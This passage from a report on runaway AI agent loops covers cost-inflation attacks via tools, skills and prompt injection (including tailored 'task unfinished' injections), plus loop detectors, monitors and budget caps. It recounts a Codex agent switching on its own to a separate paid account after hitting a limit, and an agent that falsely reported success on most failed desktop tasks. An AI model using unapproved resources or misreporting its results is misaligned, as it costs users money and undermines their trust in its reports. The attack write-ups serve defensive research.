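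Zhang and colleagues reported the risk to several companies and projects. The maintainers of MCP's Python software kit closed the report, replying that the application running the agent has to limit what it feeds back to the model. The other recipients were still reviewing the report when the researchers published.

### When the attacker can only write text

An attacker who doesn't control any of the agent's tools can still use *prompt injection*, placing instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page, in the hope that the model follows them. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier research in which prompt injection caused endless loops of actions in more than 80% of attempts. Zhou and colleagues point out that such attacks often make the task fail, so the user may notice.

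In *LoopTrap*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a less obvious attack, in which injected text leads the model to believe its task is unfinished, for example by suggesting that it cover more ground or check its work again. They tried ten such approaches on eight models, using 60 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require research and tools. With a fixed text for each approach, runs took 2.33 times the normal number of steps on average. The average was 3.5 times for GPT-4o-mini but only 1.31 times for GLM-5, and a few combinations made the run slightly shorter.

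The researchers then built a program that tests a model for weaknesses and tailors the text to that model. This raised the average to 3.57 times the normal number of steps and 3.93 times the tokens, with a peak of 25 times the steps. With up to 60 attempts at each pairing of model and task, the program at least doubled the length of the run for 86% of the pairings. It also read the agent's reasoning after each failed attempt, which an outsider normally can't do, so a real attacker would need a similar agent to practise on.

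Tasks with a clear finish were harder to prolong. One attack multiplied the number of steps by 3.58 on technology questions but only by 1.68 on mathematics, where the model can check its own answer. An open-ended request such as "research our competitors" gives the model no such way to tell when it is done.

The tools in this experiment were also simulated, and the tasks were short. If the same attack stretched a 100-turn run to 357 turns, the total input would rise to about 12 times normal, because each turn resends the earlier context.

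### Comparing the results

| Study | What the attacker controls | Setting | Largest increase | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | A connected tool | Simulator | 658 times the output tokens | The same questions with a normal tool |
| Dong and Lu | An installed skill | Real OpenClaw installation | 16.4 times the input tokens | A typical request to the same model |
| Zhang and colleagues | Replies from an approved tool | Real model services, tool inside the test program | 14,293 times the input tokens | The session's own first call |
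| Xu and colleagues | Text in a page or document | Simulated tools | 25 times the steps | The same task without the text |

The multipliers can't be ranked, because each has a different baseline and unit. Zhang and colleagues also cite a 142-fold increase from tools that send an agent from one to the next in a circle, but the code for that attack isn't public and the increase is measured in yet another way. None of the four studies in the table tested GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.2.

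Text on a web page, the attack that needs the least access, had a fairly modest average effect on each run, but its total cost could still be large because many agents can read the same page. The median coding session in the logs that Zhu and colleagues analysed cost $0.61. If costs rose in line with tokens, a page that made such sessions use 3.93 times as many tokens would add about $1.79 to each. A company with 10,000 affected sessions would lose nearly $18,000. If each session belonged to a different owner, few owners would notice the extra $1.79.

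### Evidence from outside the laboratory

The security organisation OWASP publishes a list of the ten main risks to applications built on language models. One entry, *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, covers applications that let users run a model excessively and without control. The harms it lists include financial losses, such as those from denial of wallet, and blocked or degraded service. It also covers attackers who copy a model's behaviour by querying it, so the category is much broader than agent loops.

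OWASP (2026) drew on thousands of real AI security incidents for the new edition of its LLM Top 10, in which unbounded consumption rose from tenth place to sixth. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP attributed the rise to the resources and cost needed to deal with the problem, so the higher rank doesn't mean that attacks on agents' budgets had become common. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a security vendor's summary, the entry now puts less emphasis on blocked services and more on attackers who can cause expensive computation at almost no cost to themselves.

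At least one group of outsiders has deliberately run up a real agent's costs. To defend their network, DN42 members made the scanning agent waste tokens, and they did this without access to its code.

Zhang and colleagues do not estimate how common such attacks are or explain why anyone would carry them out. The threat is limited because running up a stranger's bill earns an attacker nothing directly, whereas stolen data can be sold. Attackers are more likely to be people with a grudge, competitors, or extortionists who demand payment to stop.

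Victims may also mistake an attack for an accident. If a web page stretches a run to four times its usual length, the run can still look expensive but normal, because token use varies so much between ordinary runs. Someone would have to read the same content the agent read to find the cause.

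## Finding loops before and during a run

A developer can look for runaway loops in an agent's source code before it runs, or in its record of calls while it runs. Checking the code can reveal a loop with no limit, but not whether that loop will ever run away. Repeated calls are an uncertain sign too, because useful work is often repetitive. Both methods have caught real loops in tests, but each misses too many to replace a limit.

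### Searching the source code

IAL-Scan, the tool that Hou and colleagues built to find infinite agentic loops, reads a project's Python code without running it. It first translates the project into a common set of facts, because frameworks use different names for the same thing. For example, a cap on turns is `max_turns` in OpenAI's kit, `max_iterations` in LangChain and `recursion_limit` in LangGraph, and IAL-Scan records all three as limits. It also records every loop, model call, tool call and exit, and every line that adds to stored text.

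Next, IAL-Scan connects these facts in a graph, with an arrow wherever one step can lead to another. Some arrows come from ordinary function calls, and others from built-in rules about the eight frameworks it supports. The rules are needed because a framework may call a tool that the developer's own code only registers in a list.

IAL-Scan then searches the graph for cycles, which are groups of steps where every step can lead to every other. It ignores exits at this stage because they show how a loop might stop, not how it repeats. It keeps a cycle only if the agent can reach it and it either contains a costly operation, such as a model call, or adds to stored text. It discards ordinary loops, such as those that page through a list of results.

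The last step is to check whether a limit covers the whole cycle. Hou and colleagues give the example of a turn cap on an agent whose work goes to an evaluator. Suppose the agent writes reports, with a cap of 10 turns per draft, and the evaluator sends rejected drafts back for another attempt. The cap limits the turns in each attempt, but nothing limits the number of attempts. After 50 rejected drafts, the agent could have taken 500 turns without exceeding its cap. A developer who searched the code for `max_turns` would find a limit and might stop looking, whereas IAL-Scan would report the outer loop.

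### What the scan found

Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 public agent projects and found 340 candidate loops in 264 of them. They then used a language model, GPT-5.5, to check the surrounding code and filter out candidates that looked harmless or properly limited, which left 74 alerts. Two researchers checked every alert by hand and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects, so 91.9% of the alerts were correct. The loops behind the six false alarms all had effective limits that were hard to find, such as a framework's default of three iterations.

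The most common pattern was retries without a cap (17 cases), followed by unlimited tool calls (16) and agents that could talk to each other without a turn limit (14). Most of the other 21 cases were workflows that could return to an earlier step or messages that could re-enter the loop.

The filter gave different results when the researchers repeated the whole analysis. The candidates were identical each time, but the alerts included 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures. A developer who runs the scan once could therefore miss several failures that a second run would report.

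The researchers also tried two simpler methods on the 264 projects with candidates, again using GPT-5.5. Codex, a coding agent with access to the whole project, found 50 of the 68 failures. When given one file at a time, the model found only 23, partly because a loop may run through several files. It also read only 12,958 of the 34,634 files this way, most of them in full, because the researchers limited its input to save money.

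This comparison favours IAL-Scan because the 68 failures were ones it had already found, so it could not miss any of them. When reviewers checked the other methods' extra alerts, they confirmed seven failures that IAL-Scan had missed. Codex also had only three minutes per project, and it ran out of time or hit an error in 75 of them. Codex used about 142,000 tokens per project, compared with 4,200 for IAL-Scan, but 142,000 tokens would cost only about $1.14 at Claude Fable 5.2's input price. A company checking its own agent could afford to use both IAL-Scan and Codex, and to give Codex much more time.

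### Why 47 projects is not a rate

The 47 projects are 0.7% of those scanned, but this does not mean that 0.7% of agents contain such a loop. Reviewers looked for missed failures only among the other methods' alerts, and those methods ran only on projects where IAL-Scan had already found a candidate, so nobody checked the remaining 6,285 projects for missed failures. The sample also leaves out private code, other programming languages and agents built without one of the eight frameworks. The rate in commercial products could be higher, because their loops may be more complicated, or lower, because their code may get more careful review.

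Some loops are not visible in any one project's code. If two companies' agents keep answering each other's emails, each company's code contains only half of the loop. A job scheduler that restarts a failed agent may be configured on a different machine. IAL-Scan would probably have missed the overnight loop of welcome messages, which passed through an unstable network connection and a separate bridge program. Loops that are wasteful only because of what the agent is doing, such as rereading a file it already understands, show up only in a record of the run.

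### Looking for repeated calls

A program that watches a run can keep a complete list of calls, while the model may have lost part of its own history. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such a loss by removing the record of the latest completed call from 300 histories from a small model, Qwen3-8B. The model then repeated that call in 48.8% of samples, compared with 3.3% when the record was present. *ContextWeaver* (2026) describes a coding agent that could see only its last six tool results. In one run, 33 of its 110 steps repeated an earlier read command word for word, and the agent reached its cost cap without editing a file.

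The simplest detector looks for identical calls. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes one that converts each call's tool name and arguments into a short code (a hash), so identical calls have the same hash. The program keeps the 20 most recent hashes and catches a stuck loop within three repetitions. It then prompts the user to allow the call or break the loop. The developers added this check after agents kept making the same call, for example to read a file that didn't exist.

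Suppose an agent has to find a company's sales figures while a data export runs in the background. The program flags the third identical call among the last 20.

| Call | Request | Result | Times this exact call has appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search "Acme sales 2025" | Nothing found | 1 |
| 2 | Search "Acme revenue 2025" | Nothing found | 1 |
| 3 | Check export 17 | 20% complete | 1 |
| 4 | Search "Acme turnover 2025" | Nothing found | 1 |
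| 5 | Check export 17 | 55% complete | 2 |
| 6 | Search "Acme income 2025" | Nothing found | 1 |
| 7 | Check export 17 | 90% complete | 3 (flagged) |

The rule flags the export check, which is legitimate polling and the only part of the work making progress. It misses the four failed searches because the model worded each one differently.

The rule can also miss exact repeats if they are too far apart. Three identical calls fit within a window of 20 only if the cycle is at most nine calls long. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) describes three runs in which an agent using a desktop computer reopened the same spreadsheet wizard about every 15 steps. A longer window would catch these loops but also flag more legitimate repeats, such as running the same tests after each edit.

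### Comparing results and wording

Chen and colleagues count a call as a repeat only if the result is also the same. This rule would not flag the export check in the example, because the percentage changes each time, but it would still flag an agent that polls a server and keeps receiving "pending". It can also miss real loops if each error message includes the time or a request number, because no two results would match exactly.

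Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Going in Circles*, look instead for the same action in the same state, such as opening the same door from the same room while holding the same objects. Repeating an action after the state has changed doesn't count. They leave the step number and history out of the state because both change every turn, even in a loop.

Catching reworded calls requires a looser comparison. *AgentLoop* (2026) measures the similarity of successive calls and results. One of its measures, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of words two texts share by the number of distinct words in both. "Acme sales 2025" and "Acme revenue 2025" share two of four words, which gives 0.5. But "read auth.ts lines 1–200" and "read auth.ts lines 201–400" share three of five, which gives 0.6. By this measure alone, a threshold low enough to catch the reworded search would also flag an agent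 sensibly reading a long file in parts.

*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a program that instead acts after five identical calls in a row. Any change in the arguments resets the count, so it acts on neither the file reader nor the reworded searches. For searches, comparing only the results may work better. *MANTA* (2026) describes a program that steers the agent to read a document or answer, instead of searching again, when successive searches return the same set of results.

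### How often repetition means trouble

Even a correctly identified repeat doesn't prove that a run will fail. Chen and colleagues ran six models on CodeGym, a benchmark whose tasks need many tool calls, with summaries replacing older history. On average, 59.5% of runs with at least one repeat failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 48% and 12%. Repetition was a strong warning sign for that model, but stopping every Gemini run at its first repeat would have ended slightly more runs that went on to succeed than runs that went on to fail.

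Repetition was a much more reliable sign of failure in one of Yu and colleagues' tests than in CodeGym. They used Jev, a fast model that picks from a list of permitted actions without writing out its reasoning, in a game about finding and fetching objects. Jev solved only 3 of the 64 tasks in which it took the same action at least three times in the same state, but all 36 of the others. The stricter definition of repetition and Jev's inability to reason its way out of a loop may each explain part of the difference.

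Repetition may also become a less useful sign of failure as agents improve. Kumar and colleagues gave 361 desktop tasks to a small open model and to a much stronger agent. The small model often failed by looping. The stronger agent failed 71 tasks, but it wrongly reported success in 64 of them, and only six failed runs reached the limit of 100 steps. On manual review, four of those six were looping and the other two were still trying new things.

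Kumar and colleagues also tested a more complex rule, which flagged a run when the same sequence of three actions kept recurring over more than 40 steps and few recent actions were new. Its results matched manual review on 12 of 15 long runs. Its false alarms included an agent formatting table cells one at a time, and it missed agents that rotated through different wrong approaches. They conclude that a reliable detector must also check for signs of progress, such as a change in a file.

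### Alarms that combine several signals

Kumar and colleagues' main alarm combines several measures, including how much text the agent writes, whether it keeps reaching new screens, and whether its reasoning contains phrases like "going in circles". It flagged 42.3% of failed runs, typically 31 steps before they ended, and 6.6% of successful ones. These figures cover failures of every kind, so they don't show how well the alarm detects loops.

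In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) trained a monitor on healthy runs and then deliberately caused failures, including loops, in agents with real tools. The monitor caught between 48% and 100% of the loops, depending on the agent and task. Its threshold was meant to allow false alarms in about 5% of healthy runs, but when Dubey calibrated it on one model and used it on another with the same tasks and tools, it raised false alarms in 75% of them. Recalibrating it on the new model restored most of its accuracy, so a company that changes models should expect to recalibrate.

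When runaway loops are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose one run in a thousand is a runaway, and an alarm detects 42.3% of runaways but also goes off in 6.6% of other runs. In 10,000 runs, it would detect about four of the ten runaways and raise about 660 false alarms. Less than 1% of the alarms would be real, so an operator who investigated every one might soon start ignoring them.

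Stopping the agent automatically at each alarm would also end some runs that would have succeeded. In Kumar and colleagues' data, stopping at a threshold with a 10% false-alarm rate would have saved 28.3% of output tokens but lowered the share of tasks fully solved from 80.3% to 72.3%. When they had a stronger model step in at the alarm instead, it rescued 23 of 70 failed tasks.

### Checking for progress

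A progress check measures whether the work has moved closer to its goal, regardless of which calls the agent made. For a coding agent, the program might compare the number of passing tests every ten turns. This can catch an agent that repeats itself in different words or cycles through wrong approaches, but it may also flag one that spends many useful turns reading before any test result changes.

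The check itself can be faulty. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes a detector that was supposed to stop an agent after several attempts that changed nothing. It compared the project's files with a snapshot taken at the start and never updated the snapshot. Once any attempt had changed a file, every later attempt looked productive, so the detector could not stop the agent. Six copies of the code had the same fault. A test in which the agent made one edit and then did nothing would have revealed the fault.

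File checks can also pass bad work, because a file can have the right format and still contain wrong numbers. RADAgent, a DNA-analysis program built by Guo and colleagues, checks after each step whether the expected files exist, contain data and have the right basic structure. When the researchers introduced faults across the 16 steps, these checks caught only 39 of the 87 applicable faults.

Some programs use a second model to judge progress. In *DUPLEX* (2026), a model reviews the latest 15 steps of a code repair every five steps and lets the agent continue unless it finds a clear problem, such as a strict loop of repeated errors. *TokenEconomizer* (2026) reduces the cost by calling the judge only after a simple rule flags a possible loop. The judge receives a short digest of recent actions, without file contents, and is instructed to let the agent continue if there is any sign of progress.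 *CANDID* (2026) also has a model confirm a loop after a rule flags it, but uses the same model that runs the agent.

Judges also make mistakes. Dubey found that one, Gemini 2.5 Flash, caught 55% of failures of all kinds and raised false alarms in 5% of healthy runs. Another option is to use the agent's own predictions. *BAGEN* (2026) tested stopping a run as soon as the agent's model predicted that it could not finish the task. This saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered overall success by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The policy is not an effective limit on a run because it works only when the model correctly predicts failure.

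### Reminding the model

The gentlest response to a detected loop is a message to the model, like the one that ended 12 of RADAgent's 14 loops. Of the 12 steps where the loop ended, eight succeeded and four failed. The other two loops ran to the limit of 200 tool calls. In a separate simulation, a program designed to ignore reminders also ran to the limit, no matter how many it received.

The wording of the message to the model can reflect how certain the detection is. In *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026), the message for an exact duplicate names the repeated call and tells the model to read the latest result carefully. If the behaviour is only similar, the message says that the actions may not be identical and suggests considering a different next step.

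*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) shows a real coding run in which the agent went seven turns without editing any code and then repeated an earlier call. The program sent it a reminder to stop repeating itself and change its approach. With a small context window, a set of changes that included such reminders raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. The changes also shortened old tool results and corrected some faulty commands, so the reminders may account for only a small part of the gain.

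### Blocking repeats and bringing in another model

A program can also refuse to carry out a repeated call. Chen and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-8B, returning the earlier result instead. The model still requested a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks, about as often as without the block (69.8%). The block saves the cost of running the tool, but the customer still pays for the model call that requested it. Training worked better than blocking. The researchers used the model's own loops as examples of what to avoid and its later recoveries as examples of what to do, and the share of tasks with a loop fell from 57.3% to 6.1%. The success rate barely changed, but the model took about a third as many steps.

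In the object-finding game, Yu and colleagues had the program replace each repeated action with Jev's next-best choice. This cut excess repeats from 5,462 to 42 and raised the share of tasks solved from 39% to 62%. The share rose to 97% when a reasoning model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, took over for up to two actions after each detected loop. Many tasks needed a model that could work out what to do next, as well as a way to prevent repetition.

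Yu and colleagues also tested the takeover after one, two or three previous identical actions, on 60 further tasks. Waiting for two solved as many tasks as waiting for one and used 17% fewer requests to the reasoning model. Waiting for three solved fewer tasks and used more requests than waiting for two.

A cooking game showed the limits of this method. GPT-6 Astra won all 100 games when it made every decision, but only 83 when it took over from Jev after a loop. In the other 17, Jev had already made the game unwinnable with an irreversible action, such as ruining an ingredient. Similarly, if an agent pays invoices, a rule that blocks the third identical payment still lets the second one through.

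## Limits on steps, time and money

Unlike a detector, a limit can stop a runaway loop that nobody has noticed, but it also ends some useful runs. It can fail to stop a runaway loop if it counts the wrong thing, checks too late or leaves out one of the ways the agent can spend money.

### What each limit counts and when it checks

| Limit | What it counts | When it usually checks | What it can miss |
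|---|---|---|---|
| Step cap | Turns or tool calls | Before the next turn | Expensive turns, restarts, sub-agents with their own count |
| Time limit | Elapsed or working time | Between turns or on a timer | Fast spending |
| Token cap | Some or all tokens | After each response | Differences in price, fees for tools |
| Money checked after a call | The cost of finished calls | After each response | The call that crosses the cap |
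| Money reserved before a call | The most the next call could cost | Before each call | Costs that the estimate leaves out |
| Account cap at the provider | Everything billed to one account | When the provider updates its totals | Other accounts and other providers |
| Circuit breaker | Failures of one tool | Before each call to that tool | Loops in which every tool works |

Turns vary too much in cost for a step cap to control spending. The 100-turn run from the earlier example costs $4.22 in input tokens on Claude Fable 5.2 if every turn reads from the cache, and $109 if none does. A time limit suits slow loops such as polling but does little against fast ones like the accounting agent's, where a one-hour limit would have come too late.

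The effect of a token cap depends on which tokens it counts. In the developers' logs that Zhu and colleagues analysed, a typical turn reread about 119,000 cached tokens, read 875 new ones and wrote 214. Docker's agent program counts all three, according to the software company's *Budget*, so a cap of 100,000 tokens would stop a run after one such turn. Codex's shared token budget leaves out cached input, so the same cap would allow about 92 turns.

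A money cap avoids this problem, but it requires a price for each model the program uses. If a model has no known price, Docker's agent displays a warning and adds nothing to the total for that model. According to Anthropic's *Session budgets*, the company's hosted agent service will not start a session that combines a budget with an unpriced model.

### Default settings

Many agent products have no spending limit until someone sets one. Docker's agent starts with no cap on money, tokens or time, and Anthropic's kit for building agents sets no cap on turns or spending. On Anthropic's hosted service, a developer can attach a budget only when creating a session, and so can't add one later if a run looks suspicious. Codex's shared budget applies only if the user configures it.

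Retries, by contrast, are usually on by default. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* lists a default of four retries for each failed request from Codex to a model provider, which allows five attempts in total.

Three popular frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, let developers cap steps. Khan tested them with caps of 20, 5 and 4, which Khan describes as commonly cited defaults. Developers should check the default in the version they run and how that version counts steps.

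### Step caps tested against a money budget

Khan reproduced a real LangGraph retry loop with a budget of $0.0054, about half a cent, and compared several ways of controlling its cost, including a step cap. The table gives average spending as a percentage of that budget, in most cases over ten runs.

| Limit | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, cap of 20 | 118% | 881% | 606% |
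| CrewAI, cap of 5 | 80% | 1,395% | No run completed |
| AutoGen, cap of 4 | 32% | 908% | 172% |
| Cost check inside the agent program, after each call | 116% | 168% | 113% |
| Cost check in a separate gateway (LiteLLM), after each call | 105% | 168% | 113% |
| Reservation before each call | 12% | 0% | 34% |

The percentages depend on the budget Khan chose. The worst case cost only about 7.5 cents, so a 10-cent budget would have covered it on average. The differences between models matter more. AutoGen's four-turn cap let the agent spend 28 times as much on Haiku as on GPT-4o mini, so a developer who tuned a step cap on one model could get a very different spending limit after switching to another.

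The CrewAI runs on Llama failed because the model wrote malformed tool calls. CrewAI used up its internal retries on them before the step counter could take effect.

Checking the cost after each call let one call go over the budget, because the cost wasn't available until the call finished. On a half-cent budget, that call was a large share of the total. On a $20 budget, a 15-cent call would overshoot by less than 1%. But a call that read a full million-token context without caching would cost $8 on Fable 5.2 and could take spending to nearly $28. A check after each call is usually good enough for a single agent with a budget many times the cost of its largest call.

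### Reserving money before a call

Before each call, a program that reserves money calculates the most the call could cost. If less than that is left in the budget, the program refuses the call. Otherwise it deducts the amount, makes the call, reads the actual usage from the response and returns the unspent money to the budget.

The output part of the estimate is the maximum reply length multiplied by the output price. The input part is harder to estimate because the provider counts the tokens only after receiving the text. For some providers, Khan's program counts every byte of the request as a token. This is cautious because a token normally covers at least one byte, and for English text the estimate is roughly four times too high. For Anthropic's models, the program doubles its estimate because it undercounted the input by a factor of 1.88 in one test.

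With reservation, spending never exceeded the budget in Khan's live tests of the main program, partly because the program refused some work. The 0% for Haiku in the table means the program refused even the first call. In a separate test without a money cap, Haiku finished on its own after three steps and spent 66% of the same budget. Better evidence comes from 160 runs with varied temperature settings, in which Khan found no overspending and no wrongly refused calls.

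A simpler Python version used a rougher estimate and spent 168% of the budget with Haiku and 153% with Llama. How reliably reservation limits spending therefore depends on the estimate.

By default, the program reserved four to six times the real cost of each call. It returned the excess afterward, so a single agent lost little. With a $5 budget, 10-cent calls and 60-cent reservations, an agent stops after 45 calls because the remaining 50 cents can't cover another reservation. Over-reserving restricts parallel agents more, because each call in progress holds its own reservation. On the same $5, only eight agents could have a call in progress at once.

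Asking the provider to count the tokens before each call brought the reservation close to the real cost but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call. That delay would be small for a coding agent whose turns take 28 seconds, but noticeable in a chat.

Reasoning models make the estimate unreliable because they also generate hidden reasoning tokens, which the customer pays for but may never see. Khan puts this hidden text at 5 to 50 times the length of the visible reply and says the maximum reply length doesn't limit it, so a program that reserves money only for the visible reply can overspend.

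Anthropic's *Task budgets* says the per-request maximum is a hard cap on generated tokens, and advises setting it to at least 64,000 at high effort so that the model has room to think. A program can therefore reserve enough money for the longest reply the cap allows, but the reservation is very large. At Fable 5.2's output price, it would set aside $2.56 for the reply alone, while the 214 output tokens of a typical coding turn cost less than a cent.

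The method also relies on the provider's usage reports. Khan simulated a provider that reported only half of the real usage, and 666 of 1,000 sessions went over budget. When the provider reported only a fifth, every session went over, by an average of 138%. Comparing the records with the actual bill after every three calls cut the average overrun to 23%.

### When sub-agents share a budget

Suppose ten sub-agents share a budget with 20 cents left, and each is about to make a call that costs 15 cents. If all ten check the balance before any records its spending, each finds enough money, and together they spend $1.50. Programmers call this a *race condition*, because the result depends on which step happens first.

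Khan reproduced the race with three sub-agents and a budget of 60 units (a unit is a thousandth of a cent). Each call cost 23 units. Without protection, all three checked the balance, saw 60 and made their calls, spending 69 units. This happened in 30 of 30 runs. The runs were nearly identical by design, so they show how the fault works but can't be used to estimate how often it occurs in practice.

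The usual fix is a *lock*, which lets only one sub-agent at a time check the balance and reserve money. With a lock, the first sub-agent reserved 31 units, its estimated maximum. That left 29, so the program refused the other two sub-agents. None of the 30 runs overspent, but only one call took place when two would have fitted within the budget.

Khan's main design uses Rust, a programming language whose compiler tracks which part of a program owns each value. A parent agent can't copy its budget, so it has to split the money among its sub-agents. A program that lets two agents spend the same money does not compile. This protects against a programmer forgetting the lock, but it doesn't control spending any better than a correct lock does. For a single agent, a four-line Python counter using the same estimate also avoided overspending in all 30 runs.

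Splitting a budget among sub-agents can leave money unused. In Khan's test, each of the three sub-agents received 20 of the 60 units, less than the 31 it had to reserve, so none of them made a call. With a budget of 100 units, all three did. A shared budget with a lock wastes less when some tasks turn out much larger than others, but one runaway sub-agent can spend all of it.

### Shared budgets in Codex, Docker and TokenOps

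Codex has a *rollout budget*, a token limit shared by all the agent threads in a run. Vaughan, in *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets*, dates the version that introduced it to 22 June 2026. Developers can give input and output tokens different weights, which both default to 1, according to rka-oai (2026), in *[codex] add rollout token budget configuration (1/N)*. After each response, Codex deducts output and uncached input tokens from the shared budget, as rka-oai (2026), in *[codex] rollout budget implementation (2/N)*, explains. It also reports the remaining tokens to each model, by default every time the run uses another 10% of the budget.

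Because the budget leaves out cached input, it is a poor guide to what a long run costs. At the prices for GPT-5.6 Sol given earlier, the 119,000 cached tokens in a typical turn cost about 6 cents, while the 875 new ones cost less than half a cent. Two runs could therefore use the same amount of the budget but cost very different amounts of money.

When the budget runs out, each Codex thread finishes its current response and then stops, a "soft boundary" that rka-oai (2026), in *[codex] abort turns when rollout budgets expire (token budget 3/3)* describes as intentional. Vaughan estimates that ten threads with responses of 2,000 tokens each could exceed the budget by about 20,000 tokens. Uncached input also counts, so if ten threads with 200,000-token contexts missed the cache, they could add another 2 million.

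An automated reviewer also warned that a resumed run would start counting from zero, and nobody answered the comment in the public discussion. If nobody fixed this, a workflow that resumes a stopped run would give it a fresh budget.

Docker agents that use the same budget name share one budget. According to Docker's documentation, separate budgets would let a run multiply its spending by starting more sub-agents. The count covers all the messages in a session, but Docker keeps it in memory, so restarting the server resets it. On Anthropic's hosted service, the threads in a session also share one budget, but a budget on a scheduled job applies separately to each session the job starts. A job with a $20 budget that starts 100 sessions could therefore spend about $2,000.

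Microsoft found a similar fault while building TokenOps. In its test, a research agent passed its findings to an agent that wrote a summary, and the run had a cap of $2. Each agent kept its own count of spending, so together they could spend $4 without either exceeding the cap. Microsoft fixed this by moving the count into a shared record.

TokenOps now applies ten rules around each model call, including caps on total cost, steps and parallel calls. It tries to redirect a run before halting it. In one test, a search tool returned garbled results and the research agent kept searching. When the run had used about 80% of its budget, TokenOps switched the agent to a cheaper model and told it to answer from what it had. It then capped the length of the next reply and finally halted the run.

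Microsoft reports that average spending fell from 6.8 to 1.4 cents a run, and that runs completed under the cap rose from 18 to 26 of 27. The completion count favours TokenOps by design, because an uncontrolled run that went over the cap counted as a failure even if its answer was good. The figures don't show whether the cheaper runs gave equally good answers.

By default, TokenOps reads a local copy of the spending record and updates the shared one after each call. This is faster than checking the shared record every time, but it allows a short-lived version of the race that Khan reproduced. A stricter mode checks the shared record before each call, which adds a short network delay. The delay is worth it when many agents run in parallel or a single call is expensive.

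### Circuit breakers on a failing tool

A *circuit breaker* blocks calls to a tool for a set time once the tool's recent failures reach a threshold. It then lets one test call through. If that call succeeds, the tool becomes available again. Otherwise, the wait starts over.

In the earlier example of nested retries, one lookup of exchange rates led to 243 requests. A breaker that opened after five failures would have blocked the rest, apart from an occasional test request. It would have to sit below all the retry layers, and keep its count when the program restarts so that each restart doesn't allow another five failures.

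As with blocked repeats, the model can keep making requests after a refusal, so the run also needs a cap on turns or money. TokenOps handles malformed tool calls this way, returning an error first and halting the run if the model repeats the mistake.

The developer also has to decide which failures a breaker should count together. The accounting agent kept failing on one corrupted record. A breaker on the whole formatting tool would have stopped the agent from processing healthy records too, while a separate breaker for each record would have blocked only the corrupted one. But if the tool itself had broken, separate breakers would have let the agent fail five times on every record in the ledger.

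### Limits that did not stop the spending

*My codex session hit its subscription limit* (dev112, 2026) describes a Codex user who divided a large image and video analysis job among ten agent sessions in July 2026. When one session reached the user's subscription limit, it continued the job on a separate account that charges for each call, although nobody had asked it to. It made 1,917 requests and used 62.2 million tokens in one day, at a cost of about $453.

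The user had set a monthly spending limit of $600 on that account, with alerts at 80% and 100%, but the bill for July came to $812.47. The user doesn't know why spending went past the limit. Late usage data is one possible reason. Automatic recharges also billed the user's card three times during the incident, for a total of $329.25.

The agent was apparently doing the work it had been given, so this wasn't a runaway loop in the sense used here, but it still shows two ways limits can fail. The subscription limit worked but covered only one of the ways the agent could pay for model calls. The account limit covered the right account but did not stop the spending. A third limit might not have helped either, because Google also billed the user for calls during the same period, and a cap at OpenAI doesn't apply to Google's charges.

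Khan considers provider caps stronger than limits in the agent's own program, because a faulty program can't bypass them. Microsoft argues that a monthly cap can't stop a runaway, because the provider adds up the spending too late. Both can be right, depending on when the provider checks the cap. A cap checked before each request would be very strong, but customers often can't tell from a settings page whether they have that or only an alert. They can find out by setting a cap of a few dollars on a test account and trying to exceed it.

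After the incident, dev112 began telling agents to stop at a usage limit and not to use paid services. These instructions are worth giving, but they only work if the model follows them. Keeping the credentials for paid accounts out of the agent's reach works even when the model ignores its instructions.

A prepaid balance is normally a hard limit because calls fail once the money runs out, but automatic top-ups remove that limit. *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Branden Jenkins, who runs the software company Maxio, had a balance that refilled by $1,000 whenever it ran out. He discovered at dinner that a weekend coding session had cost $1,000. Jenkins blamed some of the waste on the agent's mistakes and some on his own habit of chatting with it until the work drifted. A smaller top-up with a monthly maximum would have kept the convenience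 while limiting spending, provided the maximum blocked further charges.

### Setting a cap without stopping useful work

Tight limits interrupt more useful work as agents take on longer tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models can complete about half of tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. An agent may work much faster than a person, but at 28 seconds a turn, a cap of 100 turns ends its run after 47 minutes. Limits that developers chose for the models of early 2025 may now stop the longer tasks that people buy newer models to do.

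A single spending cap for every kind of task has to be very loose. In the everyday logs described earlier, 99% of sessions cost no more than about $178, and a cap at that level would let a runaway loop on a typical task spend about 290 times the normal amount.

Costs are easier to predict for a known task. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, ran a coding agent on the Kimi K3 model 2,700 times, using five software problems, 12 descriptions of each problem, three levels of thinking effort and 15 repeats of each combination. Replacing a full description with a short user story raised the cost by 29.7% on average, and by 115% on one problem. Thinking effort mattered more. The average run cost 11.7 cents at the lowest level and 56.1 cents at the highest, so a cap based on low-effort runs would stop most high-effort ones.

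Repeated runs with the same settings typically varied from their average by a factor of 1.34 in either direction (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale), however the task was worded. If costs follow a bell curve on that scale, as this measure suggests, a cap at twice the typical cost would let 99% of healthy runs finish.

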